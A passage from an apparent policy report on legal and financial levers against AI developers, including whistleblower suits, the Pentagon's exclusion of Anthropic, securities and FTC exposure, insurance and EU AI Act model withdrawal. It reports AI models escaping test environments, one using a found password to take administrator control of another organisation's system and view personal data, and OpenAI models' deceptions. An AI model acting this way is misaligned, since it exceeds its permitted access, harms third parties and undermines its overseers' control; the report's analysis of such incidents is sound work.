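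The engineer could bring the suit herself on the government's behalf. She would file it under seal, so her employer would not learn of it at first, and give her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and often gets extensions that last years. She would receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department took over, and 25% to 30% if she pursued the case without it.

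Whistleblowers have already used the False Claims Act against companies with weak cybersecurity. In 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. The Justice Department maintained that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. The former Illumina director who filed the suit received $1.9 million.

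Her award would depend mostly on how a court measured the loss. Suppose the agency had paid $100 million for the model.

| What the court finds | Loss | Tripled | Her share at 15–25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was worthless without the check | $100 million | $300 million | $45–75 million |
| The model was worth 1% less without it | $1 million | $3 million | $450,000–750,000 |

The first result would easily cover the $2 million she expected to lose by reporting, but the second would not. A contract could reduce disputes by setting a price for each skipped check in advance. If the developer had no federal contract, or had a contract that didn't cover testing, she would probably have no claim.

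The False Claims Act has recovered about $85 billion since Congress strengthened it in 1986, according to *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Most of the money comes from health care. In fiscal year 2025, whistleblowers helped recover $5.3 billion of a record total of about $6.8 billion. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that letting private people sue on the government's behalf is unconstitutional, but most courts have rejected that argument.

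### Protection for contractors' employees

Employees of a developer that sells to the government also have a federal protection that SB 53 does not match. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, in force since 2013, a contractor may not punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not involve a violation of law or threaten 50 people. She may report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, a law enforcement agency, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A nearly identical statute covers contractors for the Pentagon and NASA.

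The engineer's warning could qualify even though it concerns an unreleased model. The statute requires reports of mismanagement and lawbreaking to relate to a federal contract, but it doesn't state that requirement for reports of danger. Her employer would probably argue that the requirement still applies because the whole section is about contracts, and a judge might agree.

Her case would also be easier to prove than under SB 53, because the statute borrows the rule for federal employees. Her manager's knowledge of the report and the timing of her dismissal could be enough to link the dismissal to the report. She would have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, and could sue if she had received no relief after 210 days.

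The protection excludes reports connected with work for intelligence agencies. Some Pentagon AI deals, including OpenAI's $200 million agreement of June 2025, are "other transactions" rather than ordinary contracts, and it is unclear whether either statute covers them. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill from Senators Gary Peters and Chuck Grassley that would also protect employees who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, and would stop employers from forcing these disputes into arbitration. The bill will lapse in January unless the House passes it too.

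### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The most severe loss of government business by an AI developer so far followed a dispute over terms of use, not a safety violation. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for many military purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon negotiators wanted those two limits removed. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic publicly refused the day before the deadline.

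On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. Neither man used the debarment rules. In formal decisions dated 3 March, Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a "supply chain risk".

| | FAR debarment | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
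|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Company lacks present responsibility | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch | The Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's technology purchases, including subcontracts |
| Company's right to reply | 30 days, though exclusion can start on notice | None required beforehand | Beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
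| Usual length | Up to three years | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

#### How far the ban reached

The formal orders were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also said that the section 3252 order would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system.

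Section 4713 works through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

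That caution could cost Anthropic far more than its own government contracts. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 order and the two announcements, and in Washington over the section 4713 order. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but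 the evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Lin concluded that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, that Hegseth had shown no sign of considering milder measures, and that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's conduct also weakened its case, because Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security, and a day after the formal decision an official wrote to the company that "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

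The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the broader wording of section 4713. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The majority held that this could count as manipulating the product even if Anthropic meant no harm. It also held that the company's right to contest the decision afterwards was enough.

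On free speech, the majority pointed out that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract and kept negotiating through years of the company's public advocacy, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same weeks, noting that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

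Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought all three described hostile acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The California ruling gives Anthropic little relief from the other order. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had to win only once. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the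 court would agree, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The section 4713 order remains in force in the meantime.

#### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work. A supplier that opposes a lawful use could train the next model to refuse it, and testing might not reveal the refusal in advance. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

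Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that, in its petition for rehearing, the company says the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. For example, according to the National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could also be said to "deny" the government its product.

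The reliability argument justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons systems. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, which even the government's lawyers did not fully defend.

#### What the dispute means for safety sanctions

Anthropic lost its contracts because it insisted on restrictions it considered necessary for safety. Nobody accused it of hiding an incident or breaking its framework. A developer that concealed an escaped model could have kept selling to the Pentagon if it accepted the "any lawful use" term. Other developers may conclude that strict limits threaten federal revenue more than safety violations do. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

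The "any lawful use" term could also conflict with a clause that binds a developer to its framework. If the developer promises in its framework that a model will refuse to help design biological weapons, and a military laboratory wants help with lawful defensive research, the developer might have to break one term to obey the other. A safety clause would need to state which term prevails.

The D.C. Circuit's reading might still help an agency exclude a developer that really is unsafe. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, so it could apply to a company that guards its model weights so poorly that an intruder could alter them. It would not clearly apply to a company that only hid an old incident from California. Debarment suits that case better, and its stated grounds, mitigating factors and usual time limit make it harder for an official to use against a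 company just because he dislikes it.

### Suppliers that are too important to ban

How much a ban would deter a company depends on how much business the company would lose. Suppose the company with $20 billion in turnover earns $200 million a year from federal contracts and keeps 30% as profit. A three-year ban would cost it $180 million. If it had a one-in-five chance of being banned for skipping a safety check, its expected loss would be $36 million, well below the $100 million it gained by releasing its model a month early. If it also lost $2 billion a year in sales to other federal contractors, at the same profit margin, the expected loss would rise by $360 million, and skipping the check would no longer be profitable.

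The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude a company from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes, which then stop paying for anything it supplies. For certain crimes, exclusion is mandatory for at least five years. Few hospitals or drug makers could survive exclusion, so large companies accused of fraud usually settle and sign a corporate integrity agreement. These agreements typically last five years and require a compliance officer, outside reviews and regular reports, with set penalties for each failure and exclusion for serious breaches.

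The threat of exclusion has worked better against some companies than others. In 2014 the department excluded CSHM, which managed a chain of children's dental clinics, for breaching its agreement. In 2009 Pfizer signed its third agreement in seven years, as part of a $2.3 billion settlement over illegal drug marketing. A subsidiary pleaded guilty, but Pfizer itself stayed in the programmes. Both the government and Pfizer's lawyers knew that excluding the company would have cut off patients from medicines that nobody else made.

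A ban can reach further when buyers cooperate. Since 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks have generally honoured each other's public debarments of more than a year, so a company that bribes an official on one bank's project can lose work from all five. In 2013 the World Bank debarred the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin and more than 100 affiliates for ten years over corruption, though it released them after eight. Siemens, a much larger company, negotiated better terms in 2009, agreeing not to bid for two years and to spend $100 million on fighting corruption.

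States could make a similar agreement about developers that conceal incidents. California and New York already define reportable incidents similarly, which would help them agree on grounds for a ban. But a mistaken or political ban would also spread to other states. Newsom's March 2026 order guards against that by having a state official independently review federal supply-chain designations, so that California does not have to follow them.

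These cases suggest that being hard to replace protects a supplier more than being large does. World Bank borrowers could hire another engineering company, but patients could not always switch from a Pfizer drug. Frontier developers fall somewhere in between. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", yet gave it six months to stop using Claude. By mid-April, the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

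An agency can plan for this by keeping contracts with at least two developers and testing whether its systems can switch between them. It can also limit a ban to new contracts, as the FAR normally does, and make exceptions for work that no competitor can do. The Air Force barred three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months from 2003 without closing its launch programme.

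## Reaching a developer's capital, insurance and executives

A developer that can do without government contracts still needs investors, lenders, insurers and people willing to run it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Laws and contracts already govern this kind of money, but few mention AI and none was written to enforce AI safety rules.

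| Route | What triggers it | Used against an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud case | Misleading investors | Yes, over exaggerated AI products; no known case against a frontier developer over safety |
| FTC consumer-protection case | Unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI under way |
| Ban from certain private offerings | Mostly financial fraud | No known case over safety |
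| Loan default | Breach of the loan's terms | No known case over safety |
| Loss of insurance | The insurer's decision | Exclusions are on sale; no developer is known to have lost cover over a violation |
| Clawback or ban on an executive | Mostly fraud or restated accounts | No known case over safety |
| Sanctions | A foreign threat | Yes, against Chinese companies, but not for breaking an AI safety law |

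### When a hidden safety failure deceives investors

American securities law punishes companies for deceiving investors, not for being unsafe. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements about material facts when anyone buys or sells securities, including shares in private companies. The blood-testing company Theranos was never publicly traded, but in 2018 the SEC charged it with fraud in raising more than $700 million. A private AI developer could face the same charge if it lied about a safety test during a funding round or a staff share sale.

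Companies can usually stay silent without breaking the law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if the omission makes something the company said misleading. If the engineer's employer told investors that it always follows its framework, knowing that her manager had skipped the independent check, it would have told them a half-truth. If it had never discussed its testing, the investors would probably have no claim.

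The fact must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose that skipping the check adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion. The shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion, only 0.1% of the company's value. The company's lawyers would argue that investors would not care about a loss that small, and a court could find the risk immaterial even if it alarms the public.

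The SEC has punished false reassurance about safety in another industry. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing publicly said the aircraft was safe even though an internal review had found a safety problem in its flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million to settle charges that they had misled investors. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

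Investors can also sue for themselves. In 2018 Google found, but did not disclose, a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' claims proceed in 2021, partly because a company can mislead by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, which is 350 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

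### What changes when a developer lists

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the S-1, to the SEC in June 2026, and published the filing on 26 October. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, now expects it to be ready to list in 2027. Employees of xAI already work for a listed group, because SpaceX owns xAI and went public in June.

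Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed safety failures in unusual detail. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes four models that left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, unable to complete a task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It also disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

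NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the test failures as previously undisclosed. Anthropic had reported similar break-ins at three companies during the summer, so some of the failures may be the same events. Still, SB 53 probably did not require the company to publish any of this, but leaving it out of a prospectus could have been expensive.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's offering was about 980 million shares at $83 each. If Anthropic had hidden a material failure and the news later pushed the price down to $73, the damages could reach about $9.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something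 else caused part of the fall.

Many investors who bought on the stock exchange might be unable to sue under section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must show their shares were registered under the misleading registration statement. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, so a later buyer may not know whose shares she bought.

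A listed company must also publish quarterly and annual reports and keep its account of material risks up to date. The SEC's four-business-day rule for material cyber incidents fits AI safety poorly because it defines an incident as an unauthorised event that jeopardises the company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's agent escapes and breaks into someone else's network, the victim has clearly had an incident, but the developer could argue that it has not. The SEC could settle the question by adding attacks by a company's own AI systems to the definition.

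Listing also gives employees the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which extends to most subsidiaries. Alphabet's and Microsoft's staff have long had it, while xAI's should have had it since June and Anthropic's since November. The engineer would have to report what she reasonably believed was fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, so a warning about a test environment would not qualify on its own. She should also report that the company had told shareholders the environment was secure. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the act to employees of a listed company's private contractors, which may help some staff at outside evaluators. OpenAI's employees lack this protection, but the Dodd-Frank Act covers them if they report a securities violation to the SEC itself.

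### The FTC's inquiry and the SEC's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, whether or not it is publicly listed. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating both developers. By mid-October it had sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

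The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cyber tests hack someone. Such liability goes beyond punishing false advertising, and the FTC would need to show an unfair practice that harms consumers. It has announced no findings against OpenAI or Anthropic.

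The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order requiring a developer to follow its framework could therefore lead to a larger penalty than SB 53's fine, but only if the developer broke its promise again after the order was in place.

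The SEC's AI cases so far concern companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers actually made by hand. In 2024 the agency also reportedly examined whether OpenAI had misled investors, after the company's board accused Sam Altman of lacking candour. No charges are known to have followed.

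### Access to private money and loans

American companies often raise private money under Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which spares them from registering the offering. The rule disqualifies a company if it, or one of its directors, executive officers or largest shareholders, has a conviction or order for certain financial misconduct, usually within the past five or ten years. A judgment under SB 53 would not disqualify a company. A disqualified developer could still ask the SEC for a waiver, or use another exemption and comply with each state's securities rules. The SEC or Congress could make deliberate concealment of a safety incident a ground for disqualification, but no pending AI bill described here would do so.

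Lenders have more freedom, because they set their own terms. Many loan agreements require the borrower to obey the law and let the lender demand early repayment if it does not. They usually excuse breaches too small to have a "material adverse effect" on the borrower. A $1 million fine would not have that effect on a company with $20 billion in turnover, but an order halting its main model might. A default on one loan often counts as a default on the borrower's other loans.

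The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's fixed commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slow growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. None of its known loan terms specifically mentions safety violations.

Banks could write such terms into their loans. Sustainability-linked loans already adjust the interest rate when a borrower meets or misses an environmental target, often by about 0.05 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, that is $5 million a year. To match the $100 million the engineer's employer gained by skipping the check, the rate would have to rise by a full percentage point for a year. The bank would also have to find out about the breach.

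Investors can also attach conditions, such as a board seat or a right to see audit results. But the investors best placed to insist on them often have other interests in the developer. For example, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among six companies that privately bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed, and all three sell Anthropic computing or chips.

### Insurance

Insurers began to withdraw from some AI risks in 2025. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI, meant for policies that include directors' liability cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Both apply to ordinary businesses as much as to AI developers, and insurers can choose whether to use them.

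The largest developers may instead struggle to buy enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million by late 2025, less than a third of the property damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

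Losing insurance would hurt a developer most where others require it. Business customers and lenders often require a supplier to carry insurance, and experienced directors may refuse to serve without it. A company with $131.8 billion in cash could pay most claims itself, so losing insurance would matter much more to a smaller developer.

In principle, insurers could reward safe conduct with lower premiums. Suppose the independent check reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer that covered the whole claim would save an average of $5 million a year, and one that covered only $300 million would save $1.5 million. Neither could offer a discount close to the $100 million the developer gains by skipping the check.

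A legislature could instead make insurance compulsory. The Price-Anderson Act requires each operator of a large nuclear reactor to carry $500 million of cover and to share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In return, it caps operators' liability. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, combined with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. A liability cap like the nuclear one would weaken that scheme, because neither the developer nor its insurer would pay for harm above the cap.

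### Executives

A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face 20 years in prison. But the certificate covers the accounts, the disclosures and the controls behind them, so an executive could sign it truthfully after ignoring a safety check that was immaterial to investors.

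The FTC has used certificates more broadly. Its 2019 order required Mark Zuckerberg to certify personally that Facebook was following its privacy programme. In 2023, after hackers stole customer data from the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, the agency ordered Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he may run later. A similar order could still bind an AI executive who left one developer to found another.

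Rules on recovering pay are narrower. Since December 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to take back excess bonuses when they correct their accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. A hidden escape would rarely require such a correction. A board could write a clawback for safety violations into executives' contracts. It would need to cover shares as well as cash bonuses, since shares make up most of executives' pay.

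Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. Boeing's directors settled such a suit for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid. If a policy excluded AI claims, directors could have to pay such costs themselves, unless the company could lawfully cover them.

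Courts can also ban people from running companies. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC also made her give up voting control. That second requirement would be essential at a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share and one who lost his job might otherwise keep his influence. These bans require securities fraud, so a breach of SB 53 alone would not be enough.

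Britain's senior managers regime comes closest to making a named person responsible for safety. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can punish her, but only if it proves that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

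Two banking cases show how regulators might fine an AI developer's executives personally without having to prove fraud. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

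A legislature could require each large AI developer to name the people responsible for model testing, incident reports and the whistleblower channel. An engineer's report would then lead investigators to a particular executive, who could not blame the company's culture. The company might name a safety chief who lacks the power to delay a launch, so the law should attach the duty to whoever has that power, even if it is the chief executive.

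No AI safety law in force has a comparable regime. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk, but the code creates no personal penalties. SB 53's fines apply to the company.

### Asset freezes

Sanctions can cut a company off from money faster than any of these measures. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency and order the Treasury to block property. American banks must then freeze the target's accounts, and other Americans must stop dealing with it. The target can sue or ask the Treasury to remove it from the sanctions list, but only after the freeze takes effect.

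The act does not fit a domestic safety breach. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and the property must involve a foreign interest. If a Californian developer hides an incident from the state, having foreign users does not alone meet either condition. A foreign shareholder might meet the second condition, but not the first. A President who used the act anyway would invite the same complaint that Anthropic made about its Pentagon ban.

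The Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. In December 2021 it barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, citing facial recognition software that could identify Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong listing and completed it later that month without American investors. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have also banned some American investments in Chinese AI, including in companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These measures concern human rights and national security, not compliance with a safety framework.

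An ordinary court can freeze a domestic company's assets so that the company can't hide money it may owe to victims. The freeze preserves the money for a later judgment and is not a punishment in itself. The SEC often asks for such freezes in fraud cases.

### What investors price

All the financial routes depend on investors, lenders or insurers expecting to lose money, and they may expect to lose very little from harm to outsiders. Anthropic's filing treats an incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, as a business risk, warning that it could bring public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically, so an investor choosing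 between them can ignore the possibility.

Limited liability has a similar effect in less extreme cases. In the earlier example, skipping the check added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion accident. If the company is worth $15 billion, its shareholders can lose only that, so their expected loss is $15 million and they gain by taking the $100 million. If it is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss rises to $1 billion, and they would want the check done if they knew about it. High valuations therefore give investors more reason to care about safety, though the public still bears most of the risk.

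Investors have reacted mildly to actual incidents. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price, less than four weeks after the company disclosed that its models had reached real systems. Investors may have judged the incidents minor, or thought the company's prospects outweighed them. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed its listing after a series of cyberattacks and deceptions by its models, saying it was not the most prudent time. Safety failures seem to have restricted its access to capital, but weak revenue may also have contributed to the delay. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion below forecast.

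Investors can also discourage safety measures. Anthropic warned them that pausing training could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead, and that its positions on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company predicted that "the market will reward" its safety research, though it called the returns unclear and did not disclose how much it spends, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Without that figure, shareholders will find it hard to reward the spending.

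It matters less that investors price only legal risk if the law makes developers pay for the harm they risk. Investors would then care about a skipped check because it could lead to a lawsuit. Pension funds that own shares across the economy have a further reason to care, since a catastrophe would damage their other holdings too. At Anthropic, however, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. On listing day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety requires and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise may be too general for a shareholder to sue over if he breaks it.

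## Withdrawing a model from the market

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from all 27 member states. Losing that market could cost a company much more than a fine it can easily afford. Withdrawal would do less to stop a dangerous test in California, because a developer can test a model without selling it anywhere.

### How the Commission can proceed

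If the engineer's employer sells its older models in Europe and she tells the AI Office that the company's test environments are unsafe, the office would probably begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents the act requires the company to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights and the machines that run it. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity,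 so that the developer cannot watch the tests and prepare for the next one.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the developer to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

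Only the second of these measures expressly depends on an evaluation. As the article is worded, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without testing the model if that was "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect strong evidence. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

The Commission cannot switch off a model that a developer refuses to withdraw. Under *Article 101*, it can fine the developer up to the usual 3% of turnover. Suppose the company with $20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU, keeps 30% of that as profit, and would lose all those sales if it withdrew its main model. Withdrawal would cost it $1.5 billion in profit a year, so a single maximum fine of $600 million would equal less than five months of that profit. The Commission could presumably fine it again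 if it kept refusing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would suit such a case, but does not clearly give the Commission power to impose them.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach. A developer might challenge this power because the act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on safeguards in fine proceedings, and a ban on sales arguably falls under neither. No court has considered the question.

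### The developer's defences

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that gives model developers the same procedural rights as sellers of ordinary products. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lists those rights. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking it. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The FRONTIER Act would follow much the same sequence in the United States.

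Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the act. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the developer can ask a judge to suspend it.

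One of these protections could expose the engineer. Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file unredacted. The regulation treats anyone who voluntarily supplied a document as having agreed to this. The lawyers may not pass the documents to the developer, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Even so, she would be safer using the AI Office's anonymous inbox and sending nothing that only she could have copied.

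### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model developer that doesn't answer one.

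According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

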